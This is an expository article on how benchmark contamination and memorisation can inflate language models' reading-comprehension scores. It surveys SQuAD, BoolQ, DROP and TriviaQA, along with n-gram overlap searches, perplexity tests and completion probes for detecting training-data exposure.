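# Contamination and memorisation as explanations of language models' reading-comprehension scores

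## What a reading-comprehension score is meant to show, and how memory could produce it

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a public test set in which each item has a passage, a question about the passage and a reference answer. Researchers show a language model the passage and the question, compare the model's output with the reference answer, and report how often the two agree. They usually take a high score to mean that the model can read a text and work out what it states or implies. But most passages come from Wikipedia, news sites or books, and developers train language models on the same material, so a model may have learned the answer before anyone shows it the passage.

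*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) presents a benchmark of quiz questions, including "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?" A sentence in the accompanying text begins "The 1942 Battle of El Alamein in Egypt", and the reference answer is Egypt. Someone who had never heard of the battle could find the answer in that sentence, but someone who knew some history of the Second World War could get the same full marks without reading the text.

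Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define that as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for a claim about what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes a comparison with height, which can be measured directly, unlike an ability such as reading. A score is only an indicator of that ability and can also reflect other things, in this case what the model already knew.

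### The benchmarks

Eight benchmarks recur in research on this problem. The oldest is SQuAD 1.1, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) presented in *SQuAD*. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote its 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the paragraph. For SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) describe in *Know What You Don't Know*, crowdworkers added 53,775 questions that the same paragraphs do not answer. For each of these questions, the paragraph contains a plausible wrong answer, and the correct response is to abstain.

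BoolQ has 16,000 yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) wanted questions from people who did not know the answer and were not trying to write a test.

QuAC and CoQA imitate conversation. In *QuAC* (2018), Choi, He and colleagues had a "student" question a "teacher" about a section of a Wikipedia article that only the teacher could see. The answer to each of the 98,407 questions is a span of text from the section, or "no answer" in about a fifth of cases. In *CoQA* (2018), Reddy, Chen and Manning let both partners see the passage, which could come from children's stories, literature, school exams, news, Wikipedia, Reddit or science articles. CoQA's 127,000 questions have free-text answers, each accompanied by the words in the passage that support it.

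*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains 96,567 questions that require a reader to count, sort, add or subtract. The questions are about Wikipedia passages full of numbers, many of them history articles or summaries of American football games. The answers are numbers, dates or spans of text. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions that require a reader to combine information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer is a span, yes or no. In one of HotpotQA's two standard set-ups, the reader gets these two paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones.

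In TriviaQA, as in BoolQ, the questions came before the passages, and here the answers did too. Joshi and colleagues took 95,956 questions with their answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, and only then searched Wikipedia and the wider web for documents that contained the answer. A document can contain the right words without supporting the answer. When the team checked, the evidence was sufficient for 79.7 per cent of the questions with Wikipedia documents and 75.4 per cent of those with web documents. On the remaining fifth to a quarter, a model that gives the reference answer cannot have got it by sound reading of the documents alone. (The team also released a smaller set of items that a human annotator had verified.)

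Researchers score these benchmarks by exact match, which is all or nothing, or by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that are in the model's). If a model writes "northern Egypt" where the reference answer is "Egypt", it scores zero on exact match. Its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3.

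These test sets are old but still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026) reports results for a new question-answering method on 500 HotpotQA questions. The passages also tend to be about famous subjects. Rajpurkar's team drew the SQuAD articles from the 10,000 that ranked highest in English Wikipedia on a measure of how prominently other articles link to them. Choi and colleagues kept only articles with at least 100 incoming links. There was a good practical reason for this, since crowdworkers write better questions about subjects they know something about, but it means that the web often has plenty of other text on a passage's subject besides the Wikipedia article.

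### How the passages get into a model

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual text more probable. The collection often includes Wikipedia. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) point out in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that new benchmarks often take their text from Wikipedia too.

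Contamination is the presence of benchmark material in a model's training data. In passage-only contamination, the training data included the passage but not its benchmark question and answer. In question-and-answer contamination, the training data included the question and its answer, with or without the passage. Sainz and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "raw text" and "annotation" contamination. They consider an experiment completely invalid if the answers to its test questions were in the training data. They are more lenient about the portion of a benchmark that its makers publish for training. If a model was exposed to that portion, comparisons with other models that used it are still valid, but researchers can't claim that the model did the task without prior examples.

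Training on Wikipedia is enough to cause passage-only contamination for most of the benchmarks above. Question-and-answer contamination usually takes a further step, such as a web crawl picking up a copy of the benchmark from GitHub. It can also happen after pretraining, when developers fine-tune a model on examples of tasks or retrain a commercial model on user input that includes benchmark questions. TriviaQA is a special case because its questions and answers were on public websites before the benchmark existed. Joshi and colleagues took care to exclude those websites from the documents they supplied as evidence, but a general web crawl can include them unless someone filters them out.

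A model memorises training text or facts when it stores them in its parameters and can reproduce or use them later. Knowledge stored this way is the model's parametric memory, as opposed to what its prompt contains. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, where a model can continue a training text exactly from its opening, from factual memorisation, where it can answer questions about what the text said. The paper reports that models very often learn a fact without memorising verbatim any document that states it.

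This bears on whether contamination with passages alone is harmless, as OpenAI's researchers argued in 2020 for their model GPT-3. In SQuAD 1.1 every answer appears in the passage, so a model that has learned the facts in the article has learned many of the answers, even if it never saw the questions. Knowing the passage helps less with DROP, because for 45 per cent of its training questions the answer is not a span of text in the passage. For example, one passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference. A model that had memorised the passage would still have to do the subtraction.

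### Four explanations besides reading

Suppose a model with the El Alamein passage in its prompt answers "Egypt". It may have found the country in the passage, or it may be repeating an answer that appeared beside the same question on a quiz site in its training data. The second case is recall of the benchmark item, and it requires question-and-answer contamination.

A model can recall the fact without having seen the benchmark. Histories, biographies and travel guides all place El Alamein in Egypt, and a model could learn it from any of them. Similarly, the answer to the SQuAD question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is gravity, which is explained in many texts besides the Wikipedia article on precipitation. Removing every trace of the benchmark from the training data would not remove this kind of knowledge. Recall of the item and recall of the fact are both forms of answer recall,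 in which the model gives an answer from parametric memory without deriving it from the passage.

Memory can also help a model that does not recall the answer. HotpotQA has a question about the former band of the member of Mother Love Bone, a Seattle rock group, who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun. To find it from the two paragraphs, a reader must first identify the dead musician as Andrew Wood and then find his other band. A model that already associates Wood with Mother Love Bone can use that link for the first step, even if the name Malfunkshun is new to it. The familiarity effect is higher accuracy on passages about known material when the model does not recall the answer itself. Bean and colleagues describe something close to this when they warn that memorised partial answers and closely related information can undermine a benchmark just as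 leaked items can.

Guessing from cues is different from recall. A system can use cues in the question, the answer options or the look of the passage to find the right answer without the reasoning that the item is meant to test. On BoolQ's development set, a system that always answers yes is right on 62.17 per cent of items. Clark and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to answer from the question alone and got 64.48 per cent; from the passage alone, it got 66.74 per cent. On SQuAD 2.0, a system that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9. DROP is much harder to guess, and a system that saw only the questions reached an F1 of 8.59. BERT had trained on Wikipedia, so some of its small gain on BoolQ questions could be recall rather than guessing.

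Recall of the item, recall of the fact and the familiarity effect all require the particular subject or question to have appeared in the model's training data. Guessing relies on general patterns learned in training, for example that "yes" is a common answer, or that a question beginning "In which country" asks for the name of a country. These patterns work just as well for questions about a battle that nobody has ever written about. If a score rests on guessing, the benchmark has a design fault that cleaner training data would not fix.

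None of the four rules out reading, which is the main reason the experiments are hard to interpret. A model can read "in Egypt" and recall Egypt at the same time, when either would have been enough. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *REPLIQA*, conclude that nobody can be certain a good TriviaQA score comes from reading, and the models they tested did about as well without the documents as with them. That result shows that memory was sufficient, but not that the models ignored the documents when they had them. Subtracting passage-free accuracy (accuracy when the model gets the question but no passage) would therefore be too harsh, because it denies credit for every item that the model could both remember and read.

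Reading also legitimately requires memory. One BoolQ question asks whether the television series *Designated Survivor* was filmed in the White House. The passage gives Toronto as the filming location, and the reader has to know that the White House is somewhere else. Clark's team put 8.5 per cent of the BoolQ items they examined in this category, and Joshi's team found that 17 per cent of a TriviaQA sample needed some outside knowledge. A model with no parametric memory would fail these items and could not read English at all.

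### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict the same answer on the original item but different answers when an experimenter changes it. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it acts alone. "Names replaced" means that the experimenter puts invented names in the passage, the question and the reference answer to make a fictitious counterpart of the item. A "new document" is one that the model cannot have seen before, because it was written after training or its contents are invented.

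| Source of the answer | Passage removed | Names replaced | Passage reworded | New document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Fails | Succeeds, with the new answer | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Recall of the benchmark item | Succeeds | Fails, perhaps by giving the old answer | Succeeds if the question keeps its wording | Fails |
| Recall of the fact | Succeeds | Fails, perhaps by giving the old answer | Succeeds | Fails, unless the document repeats an old fact |
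| Familiarity effect | Gives no help, as there is nothing to read | Accuracy falls somewhat | Little change | Accuracy falls somewhat if the subject is strange |
| Guessing from cues | Succeeds if the cue is in the question or options | Usually succeeds | Succeeds unless the wording was the cue | Succeeds if similar cues are present |

Without the El Alamein passage, a model that depends on it cannot work out the answer. A model that still answers "Egypt" has either recalled the answer or guessed it, and the Arabic-sounding name makes Egypt a reasonable guess.

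If the passage is restored and the Battle of Dar Velim now takes place in Quorana, a model that reads the passage will answer "Quorana". A model that relies on recall will either have no answer to retrieve or answer "Egypt" because the year 1942 and the desert campaign match the original. But a model could still guess correctly. If Quorana is the only thing in the text that looks like a country, the model can pick it without understanding the sentence. Success on the altered item is therefore evidence against answer recall but doesn't rule out guessing. An experimenter could address this by mentioning a second country, such as the one the defeated army came from.

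Rewording the passage for this item reveals little about how a model answers it. A passage that puts the fighting "on Egyptian soil" still supports "Egypt", and a model would give that answer whether it read the passage, recalled the fact or recognised the question. Only a model that depended on the exact sequence of words would fail. A report of a battle fought after the model's training would be a better test, because no fact about the battle could be in parametric memory. Here too, a wrong answer could have several causes. The model may have relied on recall all along, it may read less well about unfamiliar places than about famous wars, or the new report may be harder.

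### Comprehension as dependence on the passage

Interpreting such results requires some idea of what successful reading would be, but not a theory of whether machines understand. Bean and colleagues suggest that when people cannot agree on how to define an ability, it helps to state what it is not. Their example is that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning, and the same can be said of reading. A modest working definition is that a model comprehends a passage, with respect to a question, to the extent that its answer depends on the passage in the right way. If the passage changed to support a different answer, the model's answer would change to match. If only the wording or an irrelevant detail changed, the answer would stay the same. If the passage no longer supported any answer, a model instructed to rely on the passage would abstain. Without that instruction, a model that answers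 "Egypt" after the country's name has been removed may just be giving a helpful answer from outside the text.

The phrase "in the right way" excludes lucky guesses. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang complained that a system could do well on SQuAD 1.1 by choosing the span that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the text entails the answer. One SQuAD 2.0 passage mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. Asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, a system that looks for a nearby law will answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act, so its answer depends on the wrong part of the passage.

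Some definitions are more demanding. *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020) proposes that test designers start with the content a system should extract from a text, instead of looking for question types that seem difficult. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) uses three levels from the psychology of human reading: the surface structure of the words, the "textbase" of what they state, and a "situation model" of the circumstances they describe. Readers build the situation model partly from prior knowledge, which is another reason not to treat every contribution of memory as a defect.

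The familiarity effect is a borderline case under the working definition. A model that answers "Egypt" by reading the passage about El Alamein, but is confused by the invented names in the passage about Dar Velim, did comprehend the first passage. Its score on Wikipedia passages is therefore accurate for familiar subjects but overestimates how well it would do on unfamiliar ones, such as a company's internal reports or yesterday's news.

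## Searching training data for benchmark passages and questions

Developers keep the text they train a model on, so anyone with access to it can search it for a benchmark's passages and questions. The text is enormous, and the copies in it may be inexact. Websites drop footnotes, change capital letters and quote half a paragraph, and a Wikipedia article may have changed since the benchmark's makers copied it. Researchers therefore search for short strings of n consecutive words, called n-grams, instead of whole passages.

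### How n-gram matching works

A program first normalises the benchmark and the training data, usually by lowercasing the text and deleting punctuation. It then lists every string of n consecutive words in each benchmark item, so an item of L words yields L − n + 1 strings. It looks up each string in an index of the training data and flags the item if enough of them appear there.

Take the words "The 1942 Battle of El Alamein in Egypt" from the TriviaQA example, and set n to 5. Eight words give four strings:

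- the 1942 battle of el
- 1942 battle of el alamein
- battle of el alamein in
- of el alamein in egypt

Suppose the training data contains a family history with the sentence "My grandfather fought at the Battle of El Alamein, in Egypt, and came home deaf." The last two strings match and the first two don't. Whether the program flags the item depends on the rule. If one match is enough, it does. If the rule uses the share of strings that match, the overlap is 2/4, or 50 per cent. If it uses the share of words that the matches cover, the overlap is 6/8, or 75 per cent. With n set to 8, there is only one string, which doesn't match, so the program doesn't flag the item.

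Another training document might contain the sentence "In 1942 Montgomery's army won at El Alamein, on the Egyptian coast." A model could learn the answer to the quiz question from that sentence, but the sentence contains none of the four strings.

The last step is to compare the model's score on the flagged items with its score on the clean subset, the items with little or no overlap. If contamination helps, the model should do worse on the clean subset. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent right on 600 flagged items and 75 per cent on 400 clean ones, or 78 per cent overall. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) calls the difference between the overall and clean scores the estimated performance gain, which here is 3 points. It equals the flagged share multiplied by the gap between the flagged and clean scores (0.6 × 5 = 3). Treating it as the effect of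 contamination assumes that flagged and clean items would be equally hard for a model that had seen neither.

### GPT-3 and the argument that passages are harmless

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularised searching training data for benchmark text when they presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They had meant to remove benchmark text before training by deleting every 13-word match and the 200 characters on either side. A bug left some matches in the data, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so they measured the overlap afterwards.

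The value of n was set for each benchmark so that about 95 per cent of its items had at least n words, with a minimum of 8 for most tasks and a maximum of 13. A single match of n words was enough to flag an item. For the benchmarks in the table below, n was 13. The table gives accuracy for BoolQ and F1 for the others.

| Benchmark | Items | Share flagged | Score on all items | Score on flagged items | Score on clean items | Number of clean items |
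|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,353 | 99.5% | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 | 38 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11,873 | 93.8% | 69.8 | 69.9 | 68.4 | 737 |
| DROP | 9,536 | 93.3% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 | 638 |
| CoQA | 7,983 | 64.0% | 86.0 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 2,876 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 59.8% | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 1,315 |

CoQA and BoolQ have plenty of clean items, and GPT-3 did slightly better on them than on the flagged ones. QuAC has only 38 clean items, too few to support a conclusion, and the gap on SQuAD 2.0 is small enough to be noise. On DROP, the clean score is 7 points below the overall score, which is unlikely to be chance. The F1 of a single item lies between 0 and 100, so its standard deviation can't be more than 50, and the standard error for the 638 clean items can't be more than 50/√638, or about 2 points.

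Brown and colleagues thought it more likely that DROP's few clean items came from a slightly different distribution. They inspected matching training documents for QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, and all of them contained the source passage but not the benchmark's questions and answers. They reasoned that, because the prompt includes the passage anyway, a model that has also seen it in training gains only background information and cannot have memorised the answer to a specific question. They also observed that, across their benchmarks, the difference between clean and overall scores looked much the same for small models, which are unlikely to memorise much.

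This is a good argument against recall of the benchmark item, but it doesn't rule out recall of the fact, which the passage alone makes possible. It also doesn't rule out the familiarity effect, since "background information" may be what makes a passage easier to follow. To test either, the team needed a version of GPT-3 trained without the passages, or at least a decent number of items whose passages were missing from the data, and they had neither for QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP.

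The choice of 13 words also limits what the inspection could find. "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?" has 11 words, so it contains no 13-word string. A quiz page with a short question and its answer, but no passage, would not have produced a match, so nobody would have opened it. The search would have caught a web page that copied the whole benchmark, because that page would include the passages. The inspection is therefore decent evidence that GPT-3 had not trained on complete copies of these three benchmarks, but weak evidence that it had not trained on individual questions.

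The search can also overstate contamination. The team searched the whole of their filtered web crawl, but GPT-3 trained on only 40 per cent of its documents, so some flagged items may match text that the model never saw.

### Why SQuAD's rate runs from 2 to 40 per cent

Researchers outside the large companies can search public collections of the kind of web text that developers train on. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of such text. It covers the Pile (a collection from 2020), DCLM-baseline (filtered web pages up to 2022) and several 2025 releases of Common Crawl, a regular public crawl of the web. The program cuts a benchmark text into 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and searches for exact, case-sensitive matches. The text counts as "dirty" if at least 80 per cent of its strings appear in a collection, "clean"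 if fewer than 20 per cent do, and "suspicious" if the share is in between.

The team also runs a public monitor, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which lists the dirty share of each benchmark in each of eight collections. SQuAD's share is 2.8 per cent in the Pile and 40.1 per cent in DCLM-baseline. In six successive Common Crawl releases from 2025, it is 2.7, 33.0, 10.1, 1.5, 2.0 and 8.5 per cent. CoQA's share varies less, from 7.2 to 18.4 per cent.

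Xu and colleagues observe that most benchmarks have higher rates in DCLM-baseline than in the first of these crawls. They think this is because DCLM-baseline is larger and selects good pages from a decade of crawling, while each new release is a single unfiltered crawl. That may explain SQuAD's 40.1 per cent, but it can't explain SQuAD's jump from 2.7 to 33.0 per cent between two single crawls. A likely reason for the jump is that SQuAD's passages all come from 536 articles, so a site that mirrors a batch of those articles, or one page with a copy of the benchmark, could make hundreds of items dirty at once. The rate for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, changes even more sharply, from 0.7 to 74.2 to 7.3 per cent over the last three crawls on the monitor.

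The low figure for the Pile is more surprising, because the Pile includes English Wikipedia, the source of all the SQuAD passages, yet fewer than 3 per cent of them count as dirty. Presumably later edits to the articles, or small differences in spacing and citation marks, break enough of the 50-character strings to keep most passages under the 80 per cent threshold. So training on the Pile may well have exposed a model to the article behind a SQuAD item that this search marks as clean. GPT-3's rule instead flags too many questions, since a web page that quotes a single sentence of a passage is enough to flag every question about it.

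Results also depend on which part of the item the program searches for. Xu and colleagues search for the question in most benchmarks, but for the passage in SQuAD and CoQA. Nobody searches for the answer alone, because a word like "Egypt" appears in too many unrelated texts. SQuAD's 40.1 per cent therefore refers to passages. The 27.7 per cent that they report in the same collection for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, is lower but more worrying, because it refers to questions.

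Brown and colleagues also found more matches for passages than for questions alone when they searched a single set of training data, GPT-3's. They flagged 60 to 99.5 per cent of items in the five benchmarks with passages. They gave GPT-3 the TriviaQA questions without any documents, so they could search only for the questions. They flagged 17 per cent of those items, even though they had shortened the word sequences used for matching to 10 words.

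Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty entries into four types by what the matching pages contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6 per cent had the question and the correct answer just as in the benchmark, 2.1 per cent had the answer in other words, and 10.9 per cent had a question but no answer. A further 1 per cent were false positives, where a very short question matched unrelated text. In the first 2025 crawl, 58 per cent had both question and answer.

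These percentages pool all the benchmarks, and it would be a mistake to apply them to SQuAD. By the published rates, SQuAD and CoQA passages make up more than a quarter of the dirty entries in DCLM-baseline. A SQuAD answer is always a span of the passage, so a judge that checks whether a page contains both the matched text and the answer will find both in any ordinary copy of the Wikipedia article, even if the page doesn't include the benchmark question.

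BoolQ is a clearer case, because "yes" and "no" are not spans of the passage. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found 13-word matches in four collections of web text for between 3.1 and 11.3 per cent of BoolQ items. It notes that BoolQ supplies the passage at test time, so a match on the passage cannot reveal the yes-or-no label. The paper does not report how many of the matches were on the passage, but nearly all of them must be, since BoolQ questions are short ("Was Designated Survivor filmed in the White House" has eight words).

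The argument holds for the label, but it has the same gap as the one about GPT-3, because the passage contains the fact that decides between yes and no. The low rates are not reassuring either, because Kim and colleagues searched only samples of up to a million documents from each collection. Brown's team searched everything they had with much the same rule and flagged 60 per cent of BoolQ.

### Scores on flagged and clean items

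If most matches contain only the passage, the comparison of scores tests whether having seen the passage helps. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a low threshold flagged a large share of SQuAD's items, but the estimated performance gain was zero. The researchers also flagged 52 per cent of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, and found virtually no effect.

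On DROP there is some evidence of a gain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a small model with a billion parameters and searched its training data for matches of 13 tokens. They measured the share of each item's tokens that lay inside a match, and divided the 9,536 items at 20 per cent and again at 80 per cent. For each group they calculated

Z = (X̄ − μ) / σ

where X̄ is the model's average score on the group, μ is the average to expect from a random group of the same size, and σ is the standard deviation of such averages. A Z of −2 means that the group scored two standard deviations below a random draw, which happens by chance only about once in 40 times. The overall average was 82.3.

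| Share of the item inside matches | Items | Average score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% (clean) | 5,904 | 81.1 | −2.53 |
| 20% or more | 3,632 | 84.2 | 3.23 |
| Under 80% | 6,576 | 80.8 | −3.25 |
| 80% or more | 2,960 | 85.5 | 4.85 |

Wang and colleagues count an effect as significant only if Z is above 2 or below −2 in all four groups, as it is here. This rule is less strict than it sounds, because each cut divides the same items in two, so if one side is below average, the other must be above it. Still, a Z of 4.85 is very unlikely to occur by chance, even when the test is run on eight benchmarks.

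However, the effect is small. The estimated performance gain is 1.2 points (82.3 − 81.1), and a model that scores 81.1 on items with no detectable overlap isn't getting its result from copies of the test. The effect was no longer significant when the team required matches of 20 tokens.

That second result offers only limited reassurance, because Singh and colleagues found that searches for long strings miss contamination that raises scores. They compared four ways of measuring overlap on 13 benchmarks, using seven models whose training data they could search. On almost every benchmark, requiring matches longer than 8 tokens meant that some items on which the models had gained from contamination were classed as clean. The best measure overall counted only the longest unbroken match in each item, so short matches from many unrelated documents could not add up to a high overlap score. With it,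 they found a significant gain in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other three measures. They concluded that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination.

Little of this evidence is about reading. The largest model's largest gains were 25 points on a collection of reasoning puzzles and 18 on a programming benchmark. The benchmarks closest to reading comprehension were TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which researchers often use without documents. By the longest-match measure, all seven models gained significantly on TriviaQA, whereas no measure showed a significant gain for more than two models on Natural Questions. This is consistent with TriviaQA's questions and answers having been on quiz websites from the start, and it suggests that contamination with questions and answers raises scores more than contamination with the passage.

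The method also tends to favour finding an effect, because Singh and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the strongest statistical signal for each model and benchmark. They acknowledge that searching indiscriminately through measures could favour those that simply flag easy items. When nearly every item is flagged, too few clean ones remain for comparison. This happened with GPT-3 on QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, so the table's near-zero differences for SQuAD should not count as evidence that the passages had no effect.

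### Easy items and familiar facts

All these comparisons are correlational. A passage that many websites copy is probably about a famous subject, and it may be easier to read or attract easier questions. DROP mixes history articles with summaries of American football games. If one kind is on more websites, comparing flagged passages with clean ones is partly comparing history with football.

One way to check whether the clean items are simply harder is to give the same two groups of items to a model that is less able to memorise. Brown and colleagues did this for PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, where GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on clean items than overall. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, so they suspected that the clean items were harder. For HRM-Text, the same check gives weak evidence against that explanation. A version with 0.6 billion parameters, which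 scored 78.1 on DROP, showed no significant effect, though it should also have done worse on the clean items if they were harder. But the larger model's result on the clean group (−2.53) was not far past the cut-off for significance, so the smaller model could have had nearly the same gap without reaching it.

Memory could also contribute to a model's scores when they are equal on flagged and clean items. Facts that the model learned from other texts raise its scores on both, so the difference measures only the benefit of having seen the flagged text. Singh and colleagues found that the larger models in one family gained less from contamination on TriviaQA than the smaller ones, and suggested that the larger models did so well on the clean items that they had little left to gain. If so, a small gap can mean that a model knows a great deal.

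### Paraphrases and closed data

Exact matching also misses text that says the same thing in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such paraphrases "semantic duplicates" and use "soft contamination" for their presence in training data. They studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had already tried to remove benchmark text, and searched all the data from the later stages of its training but only 1 per cent of the pretraining data. They used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then had a language model judge whether the closest pairs were duplicates. They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, and for 77.5 per cent of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

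Such duplicates can raise scores. The team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded versions of items from half of MuSR, a benchmark of questions about long murder mysteries. The model scored 66.4 per cent on that half and 54.4 per cent on the other. A model fine-tuned on clean examples alone scored 50.0 per cent on the whole benchmark. MuSR tests reasoning, but its long stories make it the closest benchmark in the study to a reading-comprehension test. Because the experiment used reworded items, it does not show how a reworded passage alone would affect scores.

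Training data normally contains paraphrases of benchmark passages, and developers now add more deliberately. HRM-Text's training data included a large set of rewritten Wikipedia material, so the model may have learned the contents of some passages in different words, even among the 5,904 DROP items with no measurable overlap. HRM-Text also trained on FLAN and Tasksource, two collections of existing language tasks with their answers, so the matches on its flagged items could include questions and answers as well as passages. A difference of 1.2 points between these two groups is therefore hard to attribute to any one kind of contamination.

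A model may benefit from training text whose vocabulary roughly resembles a test's, even if the text contains none of the test. Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on different collections of web text, and found that accuracy was higher when a collection's word frequencies were closer to the benchmark's. This held on three benchmarks that had almost no 13-word matches in the main collections, though none of the three was a reading-comprehension benchmark in the sense used here.

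The most serious obstacle is that outsiders cannot access the training data. OpenAI and Meta searched their own data for GPT-3 and Llama 3, but nobody outside can repeat those searches, and for most commercial models no such search has been published. One substitute is to search the live web. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, gave multiple-choice questions and their answers to a search engine and had a language model judge whether each item appeared in the results. The best setup agreed with human checkers 71 per cent of the time. When it flagged an item it was right 86 per cent of the time, but it missed many items that people could find. A page on the web may also be missing from a given model's training data, either because it was never collected or because the developer filtered it out. Researchers without the data have to look for traces in the model itself,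 for instance by asking it to recite a DROP item from its opening words.

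## Testing whether models can reproduce benchmark text

Outsiders can look for traces of a benchmark in a model by measuring the probability the model assigns to the benchmark's text, or by giving the model part of the text and checking whether it produces the rest. The second method works on any model, but the first usually requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because many commercial developers don't reveal the probabilities.

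### Perplexity

Because training makes a text more probable, a model should find text that it trained on less surprising than text that it didn't. Log-perplexity measures the average surprise. For a text d of N tokens, it is

P(d) = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ q(dᵢ | d₁ … dᵢ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the model gives to token i after the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Ordinary perplexity is 2 raised to this power.

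Suppose a text contains the sentence "The Battle of El Alamein took place in Egypt in 1942", and treat each word as one token. After "took place", a model gives the last four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 1 and 3, and their average, 7/4 = 1.75, is the log-perplexity of those words. The perplexity is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.4 equally likely words each time. A model that had memorised the sentence might give each word a probability of 0.9, for a log-perplexity of 0.15 and a perplexity of 1.1.

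A single perplexity value means little without a comparison. Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, compared passages from QuAC, BoolQ and SQuAD 2.0 with two sets of Wikipedia articles. The "memorised" baseline used articles from the same period as the Wikipedia copy in each model's training data. The "clean" baseline used articles created in June and July 2023, after the release of all four models in the study (GPT-3 and three sizes of Meta's first LLaMA model). Li cut the articles to 107 words, the average length of the benchmark passages.

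For GPT-3 and the two larger LLaMA models, the benchmark passages had lower perplexity than the clean articles, and Li concluded that these models had largely memorised the passages. The smallest model showed the same pattern more weakly. These models are now several generations old, and the test covered only passages because Li could find no fresh questions and answers for a clean baseline. It therefore provides evidence of passage-only contamination, which was likely anyway for models trained on Wikipedia.

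Even that inference is shaky, because the clean articles differ from the benchmark passages in more than their date. Articles created in mid-2023 are usually about subjects that had no article before, such as recent events or obscure people, whereas the SQuAD and QuAC passages come from prominent articles. A model trained on many other texts about a famous subject would predict such a passage easily, even if the passage was missing from its training data. Encyclopedias also use many stock phrases, and a model can predict "is a city in the north of" without having memorised any particular passage.

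In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) also object that loss, which is log-perplexity up to a constant factor, cannot distinguish contaminated text from easy text. Two refinements are meant to correct for this. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, on the theory that a text from the training data should contain few very improbable ones. The Zlib ratio accounts for how far a file-compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive text is easy both to compress and to predict.

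The team tested all three detectors on 13 models with known training data. They measured each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen dataset from the training data higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent. Loss reached 75.7 per cent, Min-K% 78.5 and the Zlib ratio 89.6. Perplexity therefore helps to identify training data, but it ranks about a quarter of the pairs the wrong way round.

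### Completing a passage

A completion probe is a much stricter test because the model is given the start of a passage and must continue it word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied one to 200 books and 14 models. They cut each book into overlapping sequences of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 of each and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50.

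That probability is the product of 50 token probabilities, so it is normally tiny. Even if a model gives every token a probability of 90 per cent, the product is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. The team counted a sequence as extracted if the product was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average (a geometric mean) of about 87 per cent per token. Fluent guessing produces probabilities far below this threshold. The team checked this with a novel published in 2025, after Meta's Llama 3.1 models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no sequence in the novel reached even 10⁻¹³ per cent.

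Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But the team could extract sequences from Llama 3.1 70B that covered 96 per cent of the text of the first Harry Potter novel, and the model generated nearly all of the book when prompted with only its first few words. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the extractable share was below 0.4 per cent in every model.

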